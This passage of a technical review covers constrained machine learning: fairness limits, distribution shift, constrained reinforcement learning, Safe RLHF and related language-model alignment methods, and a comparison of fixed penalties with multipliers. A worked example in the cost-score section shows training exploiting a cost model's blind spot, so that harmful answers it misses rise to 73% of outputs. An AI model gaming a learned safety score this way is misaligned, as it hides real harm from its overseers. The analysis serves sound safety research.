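| Matching business listings, lookup tables | 15.6 / 27.8 | 22.2 / 7.3 | 22.1 / 7.2 |
| Adult, neural network | 15.6 / 7.5 | 15.6 / 1.1 | 16.9 / 0.5 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 35.3 / 4.6 | 35.3 / 3.8 | 37.8 / 0.4 |

On COMPAS, the unconstrained network violated the limit by only 0.4 points on the training data but by 4.6 on the test data. A multiplier based on the training data therefore had almost no violation to correct, and the test violation barely fell. When the multiplier was based on separate data, the test violation fell to 0.4 points.

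On the three datasets where the method reduced test violations, it also raised error by 1.3 to 2.6 points, partly because the model player had only half the data. On business listings, the method made no difference to test violations. That task has 19 constraints, 16 of them on individual countries, and the validation half contains only 5,780 examples, so some of the validation rates were probably unreliable too.

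Cotter and colleagues made the neural networks larger than necessary so that they would overfit. In another test, which used simulated data and required recall of at least 97%, separate data also helped the largest network most.

Held-out data lose this advantage if the network's weights are also trained on them. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) describes an earlier attempt to fine-tune a full network with fairness penalties on a holdout set, where the network still overfit. The two-dataset game has a related weakness. If the network has memorised the training set, the penalty on that set may already be close to its minimum, in which case raising the multiplier will hardly change the model.

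### Limits that apply to each input

Even an exact measurement of an average does not show which users the failures affect. A chatbot could meet limits on both safety and accuracy on average, but not for any single user, if it were safe but inaccurate for half its users and accurate but unsafe for the other half.

A pointwise constraint applies the limit to each input separately: ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ c for all inputs except a set of probability zero. *Everywhere Learning* develops the theory of such constraints. The training program keeps one multiplier for each training example and raises it while the loss on that example is above c. For pointwise constraints, approximate feasibility means the model meets the limit on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new inputs.

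The population problem also has a multiplier for every possible input. Each multiplier measures how much the constraint at that input affects the optimal loss, relative to how likely the input is to appear in a sample. If no multiplier exceeds γ, the dual optimum on the sample differs from the population dual optimum by at most 2ζ₀ + γζ, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors of the loss and the constraint. Rare inputs with a large effect on the solution make γ large.

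An example from the paper that has no finite γ is to minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for every x between 0 and 1. The answer is θ = 0, because x can be arbitrarily close to zero. On a finite sample, training returns the smallest x in the data. With 1,000 uniformly distributed samples, this is about 0.001. If values near zero are so rare that the probability of falling below x is roughly e^(−1/x), the smallest of 1,000 samples is about 0.14, and the smallest of a million is still about 0.07. With N samples, the solution breaks the constraint on only about 1/N of new inputs under either distribution, but under the second its loss approaches the true optimum extremely slowly.

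Capping the multipliers at γ restores the guarantee for a relaxed problem, in which the model may exceed the limit at any input but incurs a penalty of γ per unit of excess. In the example with uniform x, a cap of 18 gives θ = 0.1, so the model breaks the constraint on 10% of inputs. A cap of 198 gives θ = 0.01. This linear penalty tends to concentrate the relaxation on a few constraints, whereas the quadratic penalty in resilient learning spreads it over all the active ones.

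The experiment in *Everywhere Learning* trains a model to predict whether a given team of AI agents will solve a given coding task. The tasks come from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, and HumanEval has far fewer training examples. The constraint limits the cross-entropy loss on every example.

Training with pointwise constraints gave the HumanEval examples larger multipliers and kept nearly all test losses below 1.5, which means the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 22%. With the multipliers capped at 1, constrained training raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% relative to ordinary training and lowered accuracy on MBPP by 0.7%. The average loss on MBPP rose by 41.1%, mostly because the model became less confident in answers that were still correct.

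No finite test can confirm that a constraint holds everywhere. After 300 random trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

### When the population changes

All these bounds assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. If they don't, a larger training sample does not help. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of risky prompts and to no others. If a tenth of all prompts are risky, 1% of its answers are harmful, which just meets a 1% limit. If the share of risky prompts doubles, 2% of its answers are harmful, although the model has not changed.

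*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) notes that most fairness methods assume that training and deployment data come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when developers use a model on a different population, or when the original population changes. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) illustrates the second case with an income classifier trained on 2014 data from US states and reused on 2018 data. The change in the data could increase violations of demographic parity and reduce accuracy.

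Whether a constraint still holds on new data depends partly on its form. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies changes in the share of positive labels within each group, when the distribution of features for each label and group stays the same. Equalized odds is then preserved exactly, but demographic parity can fail. Suppose a hiring model accepts 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups. If 30% of each group are qualified, it accepts 31% of each. If the qualified share of group B falls to 20%, the model accepts only 24% of B, which is 77% of A's rate and breaks the four-fifths rule.

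A change in the groups' sizes affects constraints that compare a group with the whole population. Suppose the model accepts 20% of group A and 17% of group B. If the groups are equally large, B's acceptance rate is 92% of the overall rate. If B shrinks to a fifth of the population, that ratio falls to 88%, which violates a constraint requiring at least 90%. A direct comparison between A and B would not change.

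Several methods extend the guarantees to limited kinds of change. *Fairness Transferability* bounds the possible violation for many definitions of fairness, whatever causes the change, but its bound requires a limit on how far the distribution can move. *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* (2022) describes Shifty, an algorithm that gives high-confidence guarantees when group sizes change. Shifty needs the new proportions, or a range for them, during training. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) obtain guarantees that hold across a range of group proportions without knowing the deployment distribution.

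Knowing the group sizes is not enough if the relationship between people's features and the correct answers also changes. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) calls this change "concept shift" and describes how a fair classifier can fail to generalise under it. Developers can recheck demographic parity on current data without knowing the correct answers, if the data include group membership. Rechecking equalized odds requires the correct answers, which may take years to arrive for loans or reoffending.

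## Safety constraints in reinforcement learning and language models

A hiring model's decision about one applicant does not change who applies next. A robot that turns left, however, meets different obstacles from one that turns right. Reinforcement learning trains programs, called agents, for problems like the robot's, in which each action affects the situations that follow. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Every step brings a reward r and a cost c, such as damage or time spent near a hazard. The constrained decision problem is

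maximise V_r(π) over policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ d,

where V_r is the expected total reward, V_c is the expected total cost and d is the limit. Both totals multiply what happens t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

In the earlier notation, g₀ is −V_r and g₁ is V_c − d. For a fixed multiplier λ, the model player has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as an approximate best-response oracle.

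### Why the duality gap is zero

The problem is not convex in the policy. Suppose an agent wins a prize only by going right twice, and going left ends the run. Policy A always goes right and policy B always goes left. If the agent flips a coin before each run to choose between them, it wins half the time. Averaging their action probabilities instead gives a policy that goes right with probability ½ at each step, and it wins only a quarter of the time.

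The problem becomes linear when written in terms of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

The expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost has the same form. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, because the agent can achieve any average ρ of two policies' frequencies by taking action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. In the prize example, this policy goes right half the time at the first step and always at the second, because only runs that follow A get that far, so it wins half the time, as the coin flip does.

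*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this structure to prove that the duality gap is zero over all policies if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint strictly. A single policy can randomise its own actions, so no separate mixture of models is necessary.

A neural network can represent only some policies. Suppose that for any policy there is a network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in every state. If rewards and costs are measured as discounted averages per step and never exceed 1 in size, the gap is at most

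(1 + ‖λ‖₁) ε / (1 − γ),

where ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tighter problem. With multipliers that sum to 4 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.5 for γ = 0.99. It is weaker when the distant future matters more, because a small difference in actions can lead the agent to quite different states. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that common policy networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, so they cannot approximate every policy.

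An experiment tested the theory on a grid where the shortest route to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap vanished with exact best responses and shrank more slowly with single gradient steps. Policies that had to treat neighbouring squares alike had larger gaps, and the coarsest policy never learned to reach the goal.

The result also depends on knowing how the environment behaves. The gap can be positive if the constraint must hold for a range of possible transition probabilities, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with an example. In that example, the gap is zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

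### The right value without the right policy

A zero gap may not help a developer find the solution, as in the cosine problem with five blocks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a base and two regions to monitor. From the base, the agent must move to region 1 or region 2. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

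Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place, so the optimal value is 1/3. The Lagrangian pays 1 per step at the base, λ₁ in region 1 and λ₂ in region 2, minus a constant. If λ₁ is at least as large as λ₂, the best replies include:

| Multipliers | Best reply | Base | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
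| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | alternate between base and region 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| λ₁ > 1, λ₁ > λ₂ | stay in region 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | any policy | any | any | any |

At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every step earns 1 and the constant is 2/3, so the dual value is 1/3. This equals the optimal value, as the zero-gap theorem requires. But every policy is a best reply to these multipliers, so they don't determine which policy to use. At any other multipliers, no optimal policy is a best reply.

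Such ties are probably common. A decision problem without constraints always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but the solution to a constrained problem often has to randomise. When it does, at least two policies must tie as best replies to the optimal multipliers.

### Making the multipliers part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continually updating the multipliers while the agent is in use. During training, the policy receives the multipliers as an extra input and learns, without updating them, to act well for every setting in a range. In use, the agent starts with multipliers of zero, acts for a fixed number of steps, and then raises the multiplier of any requirement it has missed and lowers the others.

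In the monitoring problem, each multiplier measures how far the agent has fallen short of its required time in one region. When λ₁ rises above 1 and above λ₂, the agent stays in region 1 until the deficit shrinks. None of the policies it switches between solves the problem by itself, but the agent spent exactly one third of its time in region 1 on average.

The theorem assumes exact best replies and a strictly feasible policy. Under these assumptions, the agent's long-run averages satisfy every constraint with probability one, and the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the dual step size. In a larger test with four regions, whose requirements ranged from 5% to 20% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met every requirement over 200,000 steps.

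Ordinary gradient descent-ascent also switches between policies, but the network has to relearn the right policy each time. In one run on the three-place problem, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 episodes, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000, and the violation grew in the meantime.

The method requires someone to keep measuring the constraints after deployment. It also allows them to be violated for long periods, provided later behaviour makes up for the violations.

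### Limiting the cost of every run

A limit on expected cost can allow rare but severe failures. If the limit is 10 per run, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99% of runs and 1,000 in the rest satisfies it.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) limits the cost of each run instead. The agent starts with a safety budget, and each cost reduces it. The remaining budget is part of the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. Once the agent overspends, it incurs a large penalty n at every later step. With an infinite penalty, any policy with a finite expected loss stays within the budget with probability one. Training has to use a finite n, which only approximates this guarantee. The method has no multiplier to adjust, and it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only the environment.

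In a double-pendulum balancing task, Lagrangian training found policies that met the limit on average by being safe from some starting positions and unsafe from others. The budget method avoided this and achieved the best overall performance. Updating the multiplier with a PID rule made training more stable, but the final result was similar to that of Lagrangian training because the rule still enforced the limit only on average.

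With the budget method, a few runs still exceeded the budget in the more complicated Safety Gym tasks. In the pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, but values of 10,000 and above increased it, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. The method also does not prevent violations during training.

A developer can also cap the probability that a run exceeds its cost limit, which is a middle option between limiting the average cost and limiting the cost of every run. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) also adds the accumulated cost to the state, and subtracts λ times a run's total cost from its reward if that cost exceeds the limit C. Suppose the best unconstrained policy earns 100 on average and the best policy that never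 exceeds the limit earns 80. An optimal policy under this penalty loses at most 20 to penalties on average, because otherwise the safe policy would do better. Each run over the limit loses at least λC, so the probability of exceeding the limit is at most 20/(λC). If C = 10, setting λ = 40 keeps this probability at or below 5%.

### The fine-tuning problem for language models

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to earn high scores. The prompt x is the state and the whole response y is the action. A safety constraint adds a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the problem as

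maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

The reference model π_ref is the language model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, weighted by β, penalises moving away from π_ref, which helps to preserve the model's fluency and existing abilities.

For a fixed multiplier, the best policy has a closed form. Let s(y) = r(y) − λc(y) be the combined reward for one prompt, and define

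π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the model player's objective leaves, for any policy π,

β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π\* is the unique best reply, and ties like those in the monitoring problem cannot occur. If the optimal multipliers are known and some policy satisfies the constraints strictly, π\* for those multipliers is the solution. These results assume that the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a network may only be able to approximate π\*.

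Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a harmful answer with reward and cost both 1, and a refusal with both 0. The reference model gives each half the time, β is 0.1, and the harmful answer may appear at most 10% of the time. The odds of the harmful answer relative to the refusal are exp((1 − λ)/0.1), and the dual function is 0.1 log Z + 0.1λ. The model player now maximises, so the multiplier player minimises the dual function.

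| Multiplier λ | Share of harmful answers | Dual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 0.931 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 27% | 0.072 |
| 1.22 | 10% | 0.063 |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.081 |

The minimum is at λ ≈ 1.22, where the model just meets the limit. The reward is then 0.1 and the KL penalty is 0.037. The difference is 0.063, so the duality gap is zero. A smaller β makes the policy more sensitive to the multiplier. With β = 0.01, raising λ from 1 to 1.05 cuts the share of harmful answers from 50% to 0.7%, a change almost as abrupt as the jump in the cosine example.

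### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model was trained on the helpfulness comparisons. The cost model was trained on both the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels, so that its score is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones.

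Dai and colleagues originally aimed for a cost of at most zero for every response. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the expected cost instead. Training alternates between updating the language model on the combined reward and updating the multiplier from a moving average of recent costs.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, describes a similar multiplier update:

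ln λ ← ln λ + α λ × (average violation).

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive without clipping, but λ grows more slowly when it is small. With α = 0.04 and a violation of 1, a multiplier of 1 grows by about 4% per update and a multiplier of 0.01 by 0.04%. The multiplier is therefore slow to respond to a new violation after a long period of slack.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original.

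The fall in harmful responses reflects the new prompts, labels and cost models as well as the multiplier. A first-round comparison, judged by GPT-4, is better evidence for the multiplier's own effect. None of the seven fixed weights tested balanced the two goals as well as the multiplier did.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet the constraint. The paper replaces the limit on expected cost with a constraint that must hold with high confidence. RAD, a 2026 method, constrains the distribution of costs rather than only its average.

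### Finding the multiplier before training

The closed form lets one find the multiplier without training the language model. For each prompt, Z is the average of exp(s(y)/β) over the reference model's responses. A program can therefore generate responses once, score them, and find the λ with the lowest dual value. In the two-response example, this gives λ ≈ 1.22. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) takes this approach, then trains the language model once with the multiplier fixed. One version of the method uses reward and cost models, and another uses preference data.

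The estimate of Z is unreliable if good responses are rare. If the reference model gives a safe answer once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. The final network may also differ from the closed-form policy, and the multiplier does not change to compensate. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) write in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that the theory also assumes the optimal policy satisfies the constraint under the learned cost model, which is hard to verify.

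CAID, a 2025 method by Botong Zhang and others, alternates between training the language model to approximate the best reply and updating the multiplier, so each update can reflect what the network actually does. Du and colleagues describe CAID's guarantee as a bound on the gap caused by using a network, under the assumption that the dual function is strongly convex. However, repeated training takes a lot of compute, and each inner problem is still non-convex.

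*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* instead leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

### Training directly on preferences

Du and colleagues use the closed form to avoid training separate reward and cost models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. First, ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons produces a model π_r. If π_λ is the best reply to a multiplier λ, the difference in cost between two responses is

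c(y) − c(y′) = (β/λ) [log(π_r(y)/π_λ(y)) − log(π_r(y′)/π_λ(y′))].

In the two-response example, the bracket equals 10λ and β/λ equals 0.1/λ, so their product is 1, the correct difference. The second stage adjusts π_λ until these differences predict which response people judged more harmful. The multiplier then changes according to human safety labels on new responses, and the second stage repeats.

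The guarantee covers a model drawn at random from all K rounds. That model's shortfall in reward and its constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, apart from errors due to limited labels and preference data. But Du and colleagues tested different versions. One fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another started from the model with λ = 2 and updated λ for 20 steps, using a cost model from Safe RLHF in place of human labels.

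The new method did worse than the final Safe RLHF model on the Safe RLHF test prompts but needed much less memory. It scored best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The adaptive version was very sensitive to its threshold. Increasing the threshold from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the average helpfulness score from −10.0 to −4.3 and lowered the harmlessness score from −3.0 to −4.5.

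In the same ablations, the fixed version with λ = 3 scored 0.1 for helpfulness and 10.6 for harmlessness, beating the adaptive version on both at the recommended threshold of 1.495. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that adapting the multiplier greatly improved performance.

### Guarantees for the final model

Li and colleagues add an optimistic step, based on a prediction of the other player's next move, which damps the cycling. When the policy can be any distribution over responses, they prove that the distance between the last iterate and the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. When the policy is a neural network, the last iterate approaches only a neighbourhood of the solution.

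The size of that neighbourhood depends on errors in the updates and on the smallest probability the policy gives to any response, which is tiny for long responses. If each of 100 tokens (the units of text a model generates) has probability ½, the whole response has probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

The first experiment used a problem with two responses, where the reference model was already the constrained solution. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates failed to converge, while optimistic updates reached the solution.

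The language-model experiment used Alpaca-7B and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic step for the multiplier λ updates log λ using 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ instead of the latest violation gₜ, which makes it a PI rule with two equal coefficients. The optimistic version met the constraint with a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended with worse safety scores. Li and colleagues chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable, so the result shows that the optimistic version is more robust, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned ordinary run.

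| Method | When the multiplier changes | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | throughout training | none |
| One-shot dualisation | before training | the policy for the estimated multiplier |
| CAID | after each near-complete training run | the gap from using a network |
| Primal-dual DPO | after each round of preference training | a random draw from all rounds |
| Optimistic primal-dual | throughout training, with a predicted step | the last iterate |

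### The cost score and actual harm

All these methods enforce a limit on a learned score. Even if the cost model classified every response correctly, this would not directly limit the harm rate, because the score has no fixed scale. If nine harmful responses score 1 each and one safe response scores −9, the average is zero, so a model could satisfy a limit of zero while 90% of its answers were harmful. Constraining the share of responses with positive scores would avoid this problem. Each such response would have a cost of 1, and every other response a cost of 0. Reinforcement learning can use this cost without a proxy because it differentiates the policy's probabilities, not the cost.

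The cost model also makes mistakes. In Safe RLHF, its accuracy at separating safe from harmful test responses was 95.6% in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The later rounds' data included adversarial prompts, which were probably harder to judge. The human labels were uncertain too, as crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time.

Training can seek out such mistakes, a problem known as over-optimisation. In the two-response example, suppose there is a third response, an oddly worded version of the harmful answer. It also earns a reward of 1, but the cost model wrongly gives it a cost of 0. The reference model produces it once in 10,000 attempts. Solving the constrained problem again gives λ ≈ 1.05 and these shares:

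| Response | Reference model | After constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 50% | 10% |
| Refusal | 50% | 17% |
| Harmful answer that the cost model misses | 0.01% | 73% |

The measured cost is exactly at the 10% limit, but 83% of the answers are harmful, up from 50% before training. A higher multiplier would not penalize the third response, because its cost score is zero. A stronger KL penalty, with β = 0.5, would reduce the third response to about 0.13% of answers.

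A direct test for over-optimisation would track human judgments of harm as training lowered the cost score. Dai and colleagues come closest to this, since they had crowdworkers label the model's responses after each round. The harm rate fell, but each round used a new cost model and new prompts, so the experiment does not show what would happen if training continued against the same cost model.

Several later results depend more heavily on learned scores. Li and colleagues evaluated their models with the same reward and cost models that they had used in training, so a response that the cost model wrongly scored as safe would have counted as safe in both training and evaluation. Du and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, but it tended to rate safer models as more helpful, so its safety and helpfulness ratings were not independent.

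Large developers have used related but simpler methods. Dai and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Anthropic included adversarial safety prompts in RLHF, and they cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of combining separate scores with hand-tuned weights. The experiments with Safe RLHF, primal-dual DPO and the optimistic method all started from Alpaca-7B, which is far weaker than current models. Safe RLHF also covered only single-turn conversations.

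## Comparison with fixed penalties

Hand-tuned weights, like those in Llama 2, are the usual alternative to multipliers. The developer chooses a coefficient cᵢ for each requirement before training and then minimises

g₀(θ) + c₁g₁(θ) + … + cₘgₘ(θ).

The fixed-penalty objective is the Lagrangian with its multipliers held constant, so there is only one player. It runs in ordinary training code, and each step takes about as much computation as a step without constraints. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge these advantages in the May 2026 version of their paper arguing against fixed penalties.

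One difficulty with a fixed penalty is that the threshold is a constant inside gᵢ, so it has no effect on the gradient. If a developer relaxes a limit on harmful answers from 1% to 5%, training produces the same model unless the developer also changes the coefficient.

### When a fixed coefficient is enough

Ramirez and colleagues show that in a convex problem with a saddle point, the constrained optimum also minimises the weighted sum if each coefficient cᵢ equals the optimal multiplier for its constraint. For minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, that coefficient is 2. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ridge regression and the lasso, two standard ways to keep a linear model's weights small, each have a constrained and a penalised form.

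However, the developer has to know the multiplier, and usually learns it only by solving the constrained problem. If the limit in the x² example changes from 1 to 1.5, the right coefficient changes from 2 to 3.

Even the right coefficient may not determine the solution. Suppose the task is to minimise −x for x between 0 and 2, subject to x ≤ 1. Apart from a constant, the weighted sum is (c − 1)x, which is lowest at x = 2 if c is below 1 and at x = 0 if c is above 1. At c = 1 every x gives the same value, so minimising the sum may not lead to the solution, x = 1. A strictly convex loss such as x² prevents these ties.

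### When no coefficient works

Consider again the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, now with any ε between 0 and 1. A fixed penalty minimises

cos x + c sin x,

which equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. As with the Lagrangian, the minimum is always at one of these ends. Coefficients below 1 give x = π/2, which breaks the limit whatever ε is. Coefficients above 1 give x = 0, which is feasible but has the worst possible objective value. At c = 1 the two ends tie. Setting c to the multiplier at the solution, which is 0.75 for ε = 0.6, does not help, because it is below 1 and so gives π/2.

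A graph of sin x against cos x shows why minimising a weighted sum fails. Lower values of both quantities are better, and the available pairs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum of the two means sliding a straight line towards the origin, and the last point of the arc it touches is always an end, whatever the line's slope.

Gradient descent can also reach the wrong endpoint. With c = 1.2, the weighted sum is smallest at x = 0, but a run that starts above x ≈ 0.88 moves to π/2 because the sum decreases in that direction.

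A richer model class does not necessarily solve the problem, since the version with five blocks of inputs has the same jump at a coefficient of 1.

Ramirez and colleagues note that gradient descent-ascent on the unmodified Lagrangian also fails to find the best single model here, because it oscillates around the solution without converging, although a mixture of models can do better than any single one. They did find the solution with PI control, which they use as an equivalent of the augmented Lagrangian. For each of eight limits from 0.1 to 0.8, x matched the exact answer to three digits after 10,000 steps. The example therefore favours the augmented Lagrangian over fixed penalties, but it doesn't favour plain gradient descent-ascent over them.

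### Penalising only violations

Classical penalty methods add nothing to the loss of a feasible model. With one constraint, the two common forms are

linear: g₀(θ) + c · max(0, g(θ)),

quadratic: g₀(θ) + (c/2) · max(0, g(θ))².

Ramirez and colleagues exempt these methods from their criticism. The x² example shows why the distinction matters:

| Coefficient c | x with fixed penalty | x with linear penalty on violations | x with quadratic penalty on violations |
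|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 198 | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |

The fixed penalty keeps rewarding slack after x has reached 1, so it gives the right answer only when c = 2. The linear penalty gives the right answer for every coefficient of 2 or more. The quadratic penalty gets close to the right answer but never reaches it.

The traditional remedy for the quadratic penalty is to solve the problem repeatedly with increasing coefficients. *Lecture 16* (Venkatraman and Lakshmanan, 2013) gives the proof that this works. As the coefficient c grows, the minimiser's unweighted penalty never rises, and its loss never falls but never exceeds the constrained optimum. If c grows without limit, any point that the minimisers approach solves the constrained problem. The proof does not need convexity, but it assumes that every round finds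 a global minimum. The coefficient times the remaining violation also approaches the multiplier. At c = 198, this product is 198 × 0.01 = 1.98, close to the true value of 2.

A penalty is exact if a finite coefficient gives the constrained solution. Abbasov (2026), in *The Unified Separation Condition*, traces exactness to the kink in the linear penalty. Just outside the feasible set, the linear penalty has a nonzero slope, which a large enough coefficient can make steeper than the loss. The quadratic penalty's slope shrinks to zero at the boundary, so with any finite coefficient the loss can move the solution slightly outside the feasible set.

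*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), on fine-tuning language models, gives a condition under which the linear penalty is exact. Suppose a feasible θ\* and finite multipliers λᵢ\* satisfy λᵢ\*gᵢ(θ\*) = 0 for every i, and no model has a Lagrangian value below g₀(θ\*) at those multipliers. If every coefficient is larger than the corresponding multiplier, the models that minimise the penalised loss are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. With one constraint, the proof is a chain of inequalities:

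g₀(θ) + c · max(0, g(θ)) ≥ g₀(θ) + λ\* · max(0, g(θ)) ≥ g₀(θ) + λ\*g(θ) ≥ g₀(θ\*).

The first inequality is strict whenever θ violates the constraint, so an infeasible model always does worse than θ\*.

This condition amounts to having a saddle point, but a linear penalty applied only to violations can be exact without one. In the cosine problem with a limit of 0.6, the penalised objective is 0.8 at the best feasible point and 0.4c at π/2. Any constant coefficient above 2 therefore makes the constrained solution the global minimum, although gradient descent can still get stuck at π/2, where the sine is flat.

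Abbasov's condition is local and does not require a saddle point. It requires every infeasible point near the feasible set to have a direction in which the largest violation falls at a rate of at least a. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, no nearby infeasible point can be a local minimum of the penalised loss once c exceeds K/a. The condition fails for the earlier problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0, because the slope of x² is zero at the only feasible point. The penalised minimum is at x = −1/(2c), which is infeasible for every finite c.

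The kink also makes training less smooth. With c = 3 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on the x² example keeps jumping between about 0.8 and 1.1. A larger coefficient widens the jumps, so the step size has to shrink during training.

### The cost of finding a coefficient

Ramirez and colleagues measured how much tuning a fixed penalty needed to remove at least half the connections in a small network that classifies MNIST digits. They started with penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 1, then bisected on a logarithmic scale, retraining the network at each new value.

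| Training run | Coefficient | Connections kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.001 | 84.5 |
| Upper end | 1 | 25.3 |
| Retraining 1 | 0.032 | 68.1 |
| Retraining 2 | 0.178 | 54.2 |
| Retraining 3 | 0.422 | 39.0 |
| Retraining 4 | 0.274 | 46.9 |
| Retraining 5 | 0.221 | 50.5 |

The fifth retraining missed the target by only half a percentage point, but a strict reading of the requirement would favour the fourth. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, including the one that kept only a quarter of the connections, so this experiment does not support the claim by Ramirez and colleagues that removing too many connections hurts performance.

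Bisection works here because there is only one constraint and a larger coefficient removes more connections. With four constraints that affect one another, trying every combination of five values per coefficient would take 625 runs.

In their second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues compared how sensitive the results were to the penalty coefficient and to the dual step size. They tried the same 19 non-zero values, from 0.0001 to 100, for both. A linear classifier had to put at least 70% of all cases in class 0, which limited its accuracy to 80% because the two classes were equally common. The classes were otherwise easy to separate.

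Penalty coefficients of 1 or less left the share of class 0 at about 50%, and coefficients of 4.6 or more raised it to almost 100%. Only a coefficient of 2.15 gave a result in between, with 76% in class 0 and an accuracy of 74%. The Lagrangian method came within a quarter of a percentage point of the 70% target for all 15 step sizes of 0.00215 or more, with an accuracy of about 80%. Smaller step sizes raised the multiplier too slowly to reach the target in 10,000 steps.

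They attribute the difference to what each setting controls. A poor step size makes the right problem harder to solve, whereas a poor coefficient defines a different problem. The experiment supports this for one easy task, though a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a better coefficient. The methods also differed in that the fixed penalty used a smooth estimate of the share in class 0, while the multiplier responded to the true count, as in the proxy method of Cotter and colleagues. Neither experiment tested a penalty that applies only to violations.

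The median computing time per run rose slightly, from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds (5.2%) for the classifier and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes (1.6%) for the sparse network. Both increases are similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. At eight minutes a run, the seven runs in the bisection search would take nearly an hour.

### When penalties do as well or better

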